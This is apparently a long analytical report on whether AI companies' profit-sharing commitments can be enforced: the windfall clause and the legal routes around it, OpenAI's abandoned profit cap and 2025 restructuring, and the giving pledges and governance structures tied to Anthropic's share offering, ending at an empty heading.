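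The firm could also sell the AI to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this would not make shareholders better off, and give an example in which the clause takes two-thirds of the value of the firm's AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI is worth $3 trillion. If the firm keeps it, shareholders are left with $1 trillion. If the firm sells it for $2.4 trillion, the clause takes two-thirds of the sale price, and shareholders are left with $0.8 trillion. They gain from a sale only if the buyer pays more than the AI is worth, and then the distributor gains too.

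That argument fails if the firm sells early to a buyer that its own shareholders partly own. The same commenter imagined a well-informed shareholder who thinks one of the firm's units has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, while almost nobody else has noticed. The firm sells the unit for shares in the buyer and passes those shares on to its own shareholders. If the unit sold for only $200 billion and went on to earn the $5 trillion in the 2060 example, the whole sale price could fall in the exempt bracket, assuming the firm had little other profit. The distributor would lose $488 billion a year, while the firm's shareholders would still own part of the unit. To win in court, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth more than its market price on the day of the sale.

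The best protection against such tricks is a duty to act in good faith. American law implies this duty in contracts, but English judges dislike doing so, and in 2013 the Court of Appeal read even an explicit good-faith clause very narrowly. Bridge would begin the agreement by stating its purpose, then add a general duty of good faith and specific duties, such as telling the distributor about any planned sale of AI. The agreement should also ban particular manoeuvres, since a ban applies even if the judge refuses to look for bad faith. An English company could choose Canadian law to govern the agreement, because Canada's Supreme Court treats good faith as a general principle of contract law.

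Two recent Delaware cases show how much those bans could matter. Both concern earnouts, extra payments that the buyer of a company owes if the business later meets agreed targets. Like a windfall clause, an earnout lets the payer control whether the payment falls due.

When Johnson & Johnson bought the medical robotics company Auris Health in 2019, it agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris met regulatory and sales targets, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026). Auris's former shareholders sued, saying Johnson & Johnson had not made the efforts it had promised, and in 2024 a trial court awarded them over $1 billion. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the award. It reversed a part worth about $300 million, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues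 in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The contract had named one route to regulatory approval. When that route became unavailable, Johnson & Johnson did not try another, and the trial judge held it responsible under the implied duty of good faith. The Supreme Court held that the contract's text governed.

The people owed money did better in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), decided in March. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and owed up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Krafton fired three of the studio's executives and took control of its operations. The judge found that the firings were a pretext for avoiding the payment. The evidence included Krafton's own conversations with an AI system, which Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger describe in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations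 Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. Krafton had broken explicit terms about when it could dismiss the executives and who ran the studio, so the judge didn't have to rely on an implied duty.

The cases suggest that a distributor could win large sums for breaches of what the contract says, but might get nothing for a manoeuvre that nobody thought to prohibit. Proof of intent also matters. Reed Smith's *Delaware courts sharpen focus on post-closing earn-out disputes* describes another Delaware earnout case, in which the court said that decisions that reduce revenue breach the implied duty only if the buyer made them to avoid paying. An AI company could usually find another reason for selling a unit or licensing its technology.

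### Whether a firm could spend its way out

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection in 2020, which O'Keefe published on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagines a signatory that makes $11 trillion in a year and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause today might have $10 million at most, a millionth of what the firm could spend attacking it.

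Leike looked for a past legal battle anywhere near as uneven. When American states sued the tobacco industry, they won a settlement of $206 billion over 25 years, and their legal fees exceeded $8 billion. For a ratio of a million to one, the tobacco companies would have had to spend under $8,000 on their defense. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years, a ratio below a thousand to one. Leike concludes that nobody has tested the legal system against such a difference in resources.

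The $10 trillion figure is too high for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, because a firm would not rationally pay lawyers more than it stood to save. If gross world product is about $120 trillion, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe about $2 trillion under the 2020 function. It could still rationally spend up to 200,000 times the drafting budget to avoid paying.

A commenter, Brad West, replied that once a firm has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending more hardly changes the result. Richard Ngo pointed out that the beneficiaries would have just as strong a reason to spend trillions defending the clause, if they could raise the money.

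O'Keefe accepts that this depends on who the beneficiaries are. If the contract made billions of people separate claimants, they would find it very hard to organise a lawsuit. In the 2060 example, each of ten billion people would be owed about $49 a year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A single distributor owed the entire $488 billion could justify spending heavily on lawyers. O'Keefe would make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and would add terms that lenders commonly use, such as rules on how the firm keeps its accounts and where it is based. O'Keefe would most like to turn the right to payment into a security, a financial instrument like a bond. The distributor could perhaps sell some of it early to pay for the lawsuit.

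These are good solutions when the firm can outspend the claimant, although relying on one distributor also means the firm has only one party to win over or settle with cheaply. They do less about the difference between what people spend on drafting now and what the firm can spend on finding gaps later. The Auris case shows that even a well-funded claimant can still lose money over a situation the contract did not provide for. The drafters can narrow that difference only by doing more work before anyone signs.

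### What the distributor could recover

If the distributor wins and the firm has already earned a windfall but not paid, the court can calculate the debt from the firm's accounts and order payment. The amount is harder to calculate if the firm breaks the agreement before the windfall, for example by selling the AI early, because the court then has to value profits that may never exist. For this reason, *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that the clause could be practically unenforceable under English law.

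English courts try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When the loss depends on uncertain events, the judge estimates the chances but ignores any that amount to "remote speculation". Payments of $488 billion a year for ever are worth about $4.9 trillion at a 10% discount rate. If the true chance of a windfall was 30%, a firm that sold its AI just beforehand would have deprived the distributor of an expected $1.5 trillion or so. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award about $49 billion, and one who considered it remote speculation would award nothing. The firm would also know far more about its AI than the judge or the distributor.

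The loss must also be of a kind that both sides, when they signed, could see was "not unlikely" to result from a breach. This requirement conflicts with the argument that lets directors sign, because they are safest if the windfall looked very improbable at signing, which would weaken the distributor's position. The conflict may not defeat the claim. Bridge's first reaction was that a court would probably count the lost payments, because the whole purpose of the agreement is to require them. The judge would still have to estimate how likely those payments were.

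A distributor might prefer specific performance, an order to carry out the promise. English judges grant it at their discretion and usually refuse if damages would be adequate, as they may well be for a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the order would force the firm to break a contract with a third party that acted honestly, so specific performance can be ruled out if the firm has already sold its AI to an honest buyer. An injunction could prevent the sale, but only if the distributor learned of the planned sale in time, and a company can transfer software rights instantly.

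Better drafting could help with some of this. The parties could appoint a panel of experts to value the lost payments, and courts rarely overturn such valuations. But the firm would want sceptics on the panel, and experts disagree widely about the pace of AI progress. The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as more than remote speculation. A judge might strike out that statement as a penalty, and including it would make the directors' decision to sign harder to defend. The parties could name specific performance as the main remedy, although English judges don't let contracts dictate how they use their discretion.

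Paying in shares seems the most promising fix. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares if they can't be bought elsewhere, so the clause could promise the distributor a special class of stock. But creating a new class normally takes a 75% shareholder vote in England, and in Delaware shareholders must approve the change to the company's charter. Founders could get this approval most easily while they still own most of the company.

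Delaware looks like a better place to sue. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026), the judge in the Krafton case ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive and gave the studio another 258 days to reach its targets, rather than guess how much it would have earned without Krafton's interference. A similar order could return control of an AI unit to a signatory, or extend the clause to cover profits the firm had diverted. But Krafton still owned the studio. Reversing a sale to an honest buyer would be much harder, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite a Delaware case in which the judge refused to undo a completed merger for that reason.

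Legal research on the clause has not gone much further. Bridge planned to cover seven jurisdictions, including India, Israel and Singapore, but shelved the project in 2023. The advice for now is that companies outside England should not choose English law, although it is the most popular choice for international commercial contracts.

### What a judgment depends on

Courts can decide whether the directors were entitled to sign, whether the firm owes the money and, with more difficulty, whether it cheated. But they are slow. Auris's former shareholders got their final ruling nearly seven years after selling the company. If a firm's profits doubled every year, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time, and the firm could keep the disputed money while the case went on.

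A judgment is also useful only if the firm has bank accounts, buildings or shares within reach of a court that will enforce it. O'Keefe would therefore have the contract restrict where the firm is based. Better drafting won't help if the firm is strong enough to defy or corrupt the courts.

The government could also cancel the debt legally. Bridge assumes that the rule of law will still hold once windfall profits arrive, but notes that the British Parliament could pass a law to void the agreement or transfer the firm's assets to the Crown.

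## What became of OpenAI's cap on investors' profits?

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is the closest thing so far to a test of a windfall clause. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it gave up the cap in 2025. The nonprofit that had been promised the profits above the cap received ordinary shares instead, and now owns about a quarter of the company. Under the cap, it would have had a claim to nearly all the profits if OpenAI became as rich as its founders predicted.

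### How the cap worked

OpenAI had been a nonprofit since 2015, and by 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. It set up a company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. When it announced the plan, OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

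As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would not reach the cap until that stake had returned $1 billion. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor, so this arrangement had no single threshold, unlike a windfall clause. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI would not disclose the cap for Microsoft, which invested after the first round. Outsiders therefore could not work out how much OpenAI had to earn before the nonprofit received anything.

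On paper, the nonprofit was in a much stronger position than a distributor with a contract, because its own board ran the company and it did not have to sue for its money. Investors agreed in writing that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on payouts to investors. But OpenAI also warned in the announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". The nonprofit's directors could give up its claim, and nobody outside OpenAI had a contract entitling them to the excess profits.

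### How the cap changed before 2025

At first the terms became more favourable to the public. In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public evidence. The figure apparently applied to new investors. If the cap were five times the investment, for example, a $10 million investment could return no more than $50 million, and the nonprofit would start to benefit much sooner than under a higher cap.

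The same post cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years. After seven rises, a cap of 100 times the investment would become 358 times, and the first-round investor whose stake earned $3 billion would owe the nonprofit nothing. An investor already at the cap would owe more only if the stake kept growing faster than 20% a year. If the reports were right, OpenAI had greatly weakened the commitment two years before it announced it was dropping the cap.

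### What replaced it

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself, while the nonprofit ran charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Press reports the next month put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, estimates that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

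The final deal, which closed on October 28, 2025, was more generous. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone now owns the same type of stock, with no cap.

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the more the price has risen, the more shares the foundation gets. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" but does not give a number.

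### At what values the public gained or lost

Comparing the two claims requires an estimate of how much the capped investors could have received in total. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine put it at about $272 billion. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes this figure in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* but considers it too low. On Levine's estimate, the capped investors would take the first $272 billion of OpenAI's eventual value, and the nonprofit would take the rest. If all the caps rose by 20% a year for ten years, the investors' total would reach about $1.68 trillion.

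The table compares the nonprofit's claim under both assumptions with its new 26% stake. It treats all the capped investors as one group, and it leaves out shares sold later and the ordinary stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before. The $852 billion row uses the valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, from June 2026.

| What OpenAI is eventually worth | Old claim, caps total $272 billion | Old claim, caps total $1.68 trillion | New 26% stake |
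|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $580 billion | $0 | $222 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.73 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $8.32 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The public loses from the exchange if OpenAI ends up worth more than about $370 billion, using Levine's figure, or about $2.3 trillion, using the higher caps. Below those values the new stake is better. If OpenAI never reaches the caps, the foundation still has something, when it would otherwise have had almost nothing.

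At a $10 trillion valuation, even with the higher caps, the warrant would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26% to 83% to match its old claim. That seems very unlikely, since other shareholders would have to give up more than three-quarters of what they own.

OpenAI's market value today is also a poor guide to which row applies, because it averages over very different futures. Suppose OpenAI has a 10% chance of being worth $5 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing. On average it is worth $500 billion, and a 26% stake is worth $130 billion. The old claim would be worth about $473 billion on average with Levine's caps and $332 billion with the higher ones, because OpenAI far exceeds the caps in the only outcome where it has any value. The exchange looks worse for the public the more one expects AI to make OpenAI extraordinarily rich.

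Nobody outside the negotiations can do this calculation properly, because OpenAI has not published the individual caps, their total or the number of shares under the warrant. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but her announcement does not include a valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

### The case for the exchange

OpenAI's main argument for restructuring is that it needed the money. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, the company's lawyers said the change was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). As part of the October deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported. Few investors will finance a business on that scale for a limited return when its rivals offer an unlimited one. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*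 notes that the restructuring also opened the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. The company filed confidentially to do so in June 2026.

This is a good argument for selling uncapped shares to new investors. As thezvi points out, it is a much weaker argument for removing the caps on early investors, who had already agreed to them and handed over their money. OpenAI may have needed the consent of Microsoft or others for other parts of the deal, and they may have demanded uncapped shares in return. If so, their bargaining power would explain the concession.

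The other argument is that a large stake now is better than a remote claim. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), writes that the foundation has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do. The nonprofit had only about $14 million at the start of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It could sell some of those shares long before the old caps would have paid anything, and spend the proceeds on problems that arise before the windfall.

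The OpenAI Foundation has spent little so far. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, about 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year. It has pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but has given no schedule for spending it. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

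A billion dollars a year is a great deal for a charity that had almost no money two years ago, but it is only 0.6% of the foundation's assets. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule doesn't apply to it because it still counts as a public charity. Selling shares will probably become easier if OpenAI goes public, so the next few years will be a fairer test of the argument for having resources early.

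### The case against it

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI kept the cap while it cost investors nothing and dropped it when it began to matter. In 2019 a hundredfold return seemed unlikely. By October 2025 the company was worth nearly twice Levine's estimate of the most that capped investors could receive in total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

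thezvi calls the exchange a theft of more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. With Levine's caps, those losses correspond to an OpenAI that is eventually worth about $700 billion and a little over $1 trillion. The lower figure is plausible, since investors already value the company at more than that. But it depends on the caps having stayed close to Levine's estimate, and if they had really started to rise by 20% a year, investors had already recovered part of the public's claim before the restructuring.

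Not For Private Gain is more cautious. It says it would be good news if the 26% stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, judged by the financial projections OpenAI shows its investors. Otherwise, it says, the public has lost money OpenAI had promised. It also objects to the warrant's deadline because the share price must rise tenfold within 15 years, so the foundation could gain from releasing AI quickly when its job is to be careful.

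The nonprofit also lost some of its power in the exchange. OpenAI had previously reserved any AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, but that reservation no longer applies. The nonprofit can still appoint and dismiss the company's directors, but when the deal closed, all but one of its own directors also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

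The overlap in directors helps explain how OpenAI could drop the cap. The foundation's board approved the terms unanimously, on the advice of independent financial advisers. Its directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, but most were also responsible for a company that wanted to raise money. A distributor with no ties to the firm would at least have bargained separately, and could have refused the terms.

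### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he gave money to and enriched themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He sought $134 billion, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

On May 18 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury ruled only on timing, so no court has decided whether OpenAI was entitled to abandon its original structure. Musk announced that he would appeal.

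The cap was central to the argument about timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. According to the Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. (Not For Private Gain treat the old profit rights as lasting until the 2025 restructuring.)

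A similar deadline would help a windfall clause survive shareholders' lawsuits, but in Musk's case the deadline protected the party that had made the promise. A donor who sues early may have no loss to show because the profits have not arrived and the promise still stands, but one who waits to see whether the company keeps the promise may miss the deadline.

### Who could force concessions

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, their states' chief legal officers, succeeded where Musk did not. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, wherever they are incorporated.

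The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could both go to court to stop a charity from giving away its property. OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring and raise more capital, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed it for years. This gave the attorneys general bargaining power. Jennings began her review in October 2024. After she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the nonprofit from control.

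Most of what they won was power over safety. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of an AI model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. A second director of the nonprofit had to leave the company's board within a year of the deal. Even thezvi thought these terms were better than expected and said they could matter more than the money if people honour them.

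The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior people from OpenAI to be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, and it must pay for any experts the state hires to review such a change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

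The terms have gaps. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. The foundation's board can give up the special shares that carry the foundation's control, and the memorandum requires only notice to the state.

The financial terms are harder to credit to the attorneys general. Jennings said that fair payment for the nonprofit was one of her aims, and its stake, reported at between 9% and 19% of the company, rose to 26% during her review. But neither her announcement nor the California memorandum sets a minimum for that stake or requires the foundation to spend any of it, and the stake will shrink as OpenAI issues new shares. In accepting the price, Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own statement that the deal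 was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

California supervises OpenAI, but it also had an economic interest in accommodating the company. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California. The state would benefit even more if the company grew.

The attorneys general also had the most leverage before the deal closed, when OpenAI was waiting for them to decide. Now that the deal has closed, they would have to take OpenAI to court to enforce the terms. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy" about doing that.

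## What do the giving pledges of AI founders and staff bind them to?

The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 share offering. Nobody could make them do it, whereas OpenAI's early investors signed agreements that capped their returns. Anthropic's staff and the company itself have promised to give more. Most of the promised stock still belongs to the people who pledged it or to a subsidiary of the company.

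### From an announcement to a gift

Someone who announces a plan to give money away is usually not legally bound to do so. A charity can sue only over a promise made to it, and donors rarely name a charity, an amount or a date in their announcements.

A signed pledge to a particular charity can be a debt, under the same rules as a windfall clause. A hospital that started building a new wing because a donor had signed a pledge of $100 million would have a good case for payment, even against the donor's estate. But charities seldom sue living donors, because that would discourage other donors.

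The donor can also give the shares permanently to a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, and get the tax deduction at once. A private foundation is a charity that a single family or company usually funds and often runs. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The charity owns what is in the account and the donor recommends grants, which the charity nearly always makes.

But the money may not reach anyone for years, because the 5% annual payout rule for private foundations does not cover donor-advised funds. A payout can also go to another nonprofit tied to the donor. Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of what Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit.

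### What the co-founders have promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the co-founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic repeated the pledge in its S-1, the disclosure document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Each co-founder has pledged 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes, according to the S-1 as reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The S-1 also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). The timing, amounts and recipients are undecided.

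That wording would probably defeat any lawsuit. A charity claiming it had relied on the promise would have to explain why it did so when the people who made the promise had publicly called it revocable. They also named no charity, so it is hard to see who would sue.

Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reproduces the ownership table from the S-1. The co-founders hold between 232 million and 244 million shares each, 1,685.5 million in all, or about 10% of the company. The pledged 80% is 1,348 million shares, worth $111.9 billion at the offering price of $83. Every $10 change in the share price changes that value by about $13.5 billion.

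The share count is slightly too high because it includes stock options that the co-founders would have to pay to exercise, but these are less than 1% of the total. A bigger uncertainty is what the 80% applies to, because the pledge doesn't fix a date for counting the co-founders' shares, and all seven were listed as sellers in the offering. A founder who sold a fifth of their stake and later gave away 80% of the rest could argue that they had kept the promise, although they would have given 64% of the original holding.

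The table shows one completed gift. Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, into donor-advised funds. That is about 0.3% of what the seven have pledged together. Other co-founders may have given shares too, but the table lists shares by who controls the votes, so their gifts would appear only if they had kept the votes.

Two proxies in the S-1's exhibits let Amodei keep the votes on shares held by charities. Rijo notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that these proxies are irrevocable. The charities therefore cannot end Amodei's right to vote their shares, even though the co-founders can withdraw their pledge at any time.

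### The staff's donations and the company's own fund

About half of Anthropic's staff are in a programme in which the company matches the shares they donate. Anthropic adds three shares for each one donated by a longer-serving employee, and one for each donated by a newer employee. TechCrunch, quoted by Canelakes, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock at $95 a share, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. That is an average match of about 2.3 to 1, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock comes from longer-serving employees.

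The match gives employees a stronger reason to keep their pledges than the co-founders have. For each pledged share an employee keeps by backing out, the chosen charity presumably loses up to four. Anthropic also included a non-cash expense for giving in the figures it showed to prospective investors, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Anthropic itself has transferred 846.8 million nonvoting shares, 5% of the company, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers displaced by AI. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

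The fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity, and Anthropic wholly owns it, so Anthropic in effect owns 5% of itself until the fund sells or donates some shares. Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility between different kinds of giving. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also chose a limited liability company in 2015, when they pledged 99% of their Facebook shares. But a parent can normally close such a company and take back its assets, and if the parent went bankrupt, its creditors could pursue them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI because a charity's property was at stake, and they would probably have much less influence over a subsidiary of a business.

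The following table values all of these promises at $83 a share. The figures for staff are converted from TechCrunch's estimate.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Who has the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' 80% pledge | 1,348 million | $112 billion | The co-founders, who can change their minds |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | A subsidiary of Anthropic |
| Staff donations | About 242 million | $20 billion | Staff, or donor-advised funds and charities once given |
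| Company match | About 558 million | $46 billion | Anthropic, until it matches a gift |

Together these come to about 3 billion shares, or nearly 18% of the company. That is close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic said would go to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The co-founders' pledge and the company's fund make up nearly three-quarters of these shares, and no outsider could enforce either.

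### A fund that grows with the company

The Public Benefit Fund shares one feature with a windfall clause. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price, which would put the first increase at $124.50 a share. Canelakes reported that the stock closed at $87.64 on November 23, about 6% above the offering price.

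How much of the company the fund could eventually hold depends on whether each 50% step is measured from the previous threshold or from the original share price, which Anthropic has not yet explained. Suppose the share price rises tenfold, to $830. If each step is 50% above the last, the price passes five thresholds ($124.50, $186.75, $280, $420 and $630) and the fund could reach 15% of the company. If each step is half of the original price, or $41.50, the price passes 18 thresholds and the fund could reach 41%. Anthropic has said it will give more details of the milestones and the fund's governance in the coming months.

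On either reading, the public's portion rises as the company gets richer, as O'Keefe and colleagues wanted with the windfall function. It would also start far sooner than their 20% bracket. But the board decides whether to take each step. A signatory to a windfall clause would owe the money, whereas Anthropic's directors could decide, once the company reached a threshold, that it needed the shares for something else.

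### What the share offering changed

The offering gave the pledged stock a public price and, eventually, a market in which charities can sell it, but it released little of the stock immediately. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The co-founders' restrictions last up to a year, though some of their shares could be released about halfway through. It would be unfair to read much into the lack of large gifts before these restrictions end.

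Cash gifts have started on a smaller scale. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation for local nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter. The company has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help the organizations use AI.

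Publishing the pledge in a prospectus probably makes it more embarrassing to abandon, because journalists and employees can now compare the co-founders' later gifts with the holdings in the S-1. The prospectus also describes the pledge as "revocable".

### What Anthropic's corporate form requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must weigh the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose concerns how the company builds AI, so the board could meet its duty by reinvesting all profits in safer models, without sharing any of them.

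Members of the public could not sue over the duty either. As Anthropic explains in *The Long Term Benefit Trust*, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. If a public benefit corporation is listed, Delaware law lets stockholders sue over the duty only if they together own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, whichever is less.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people other than investors some control over its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a single Class T share, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. Four of the five trustee seats are filled. The current trustees are the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

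The Class T share has no economic rights, so the trust receives no dividends and would get nothing if Anthropic were sold. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The trust influences money indirectly, through the directors it elects, who will help decide whether the Public Benefit Fund gets its extra 2%.

The S-1 also confirms that the co-founders have a supervoting share. A company they own together holds the one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that issuing new stock cannot dilute this voting power. If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has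 had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days.

A co-founder stays in the group by keeping just 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the offering. Founders often hold on to stock to keep control, but Anthropic's could give away 80% without losing any, which removes a common excuse for delay. Even if they fully honoured their pledges, the same people would remain in charge. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust therefore could not stop the co-founders from keeping their money, and it might not be able to protect the company's fund from them either.

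### How earlier pledges turned out

The Giving Pledge is the best guide to how rich people treat promises of this kind. Its signatories can give during their lives or in their wills. Elon Musk signed in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group in Washington, focuses on the 57 American individuals and couples who signed the pledge in 2010. Thirty-two of them were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation (about 6.7% a year), not counting whatever they gave away. The report found only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had met the pledge. Of the 22 signatories who had died, eight had met it. The 2010 group had given an estimated $206 billion, about 80% of it to private foundations.

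The Giving Pledge's organisers called the study misleading and said it left out major kinds of giving. The growth figure also covers only people who were still billionaires, so it leaves out anyone who gave enough to drop off the list. Most signatories are still alive and can fulfil the pledge in their wills. The figures for the 22 who have died are harder to dismiss, because those people have no more time to give, but the group is small.

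Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), thinks AI donors may move faster because they feel both the danger and the promise of the technology. He also says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". One advantage of pledging 80% of a stake over pledging half a fortune is that the pledge rises automatically with the share price. The 2010 signatories' money grew faster than they gave it away, and AI stock could make that problem much worse.

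### Who chooses the recipients

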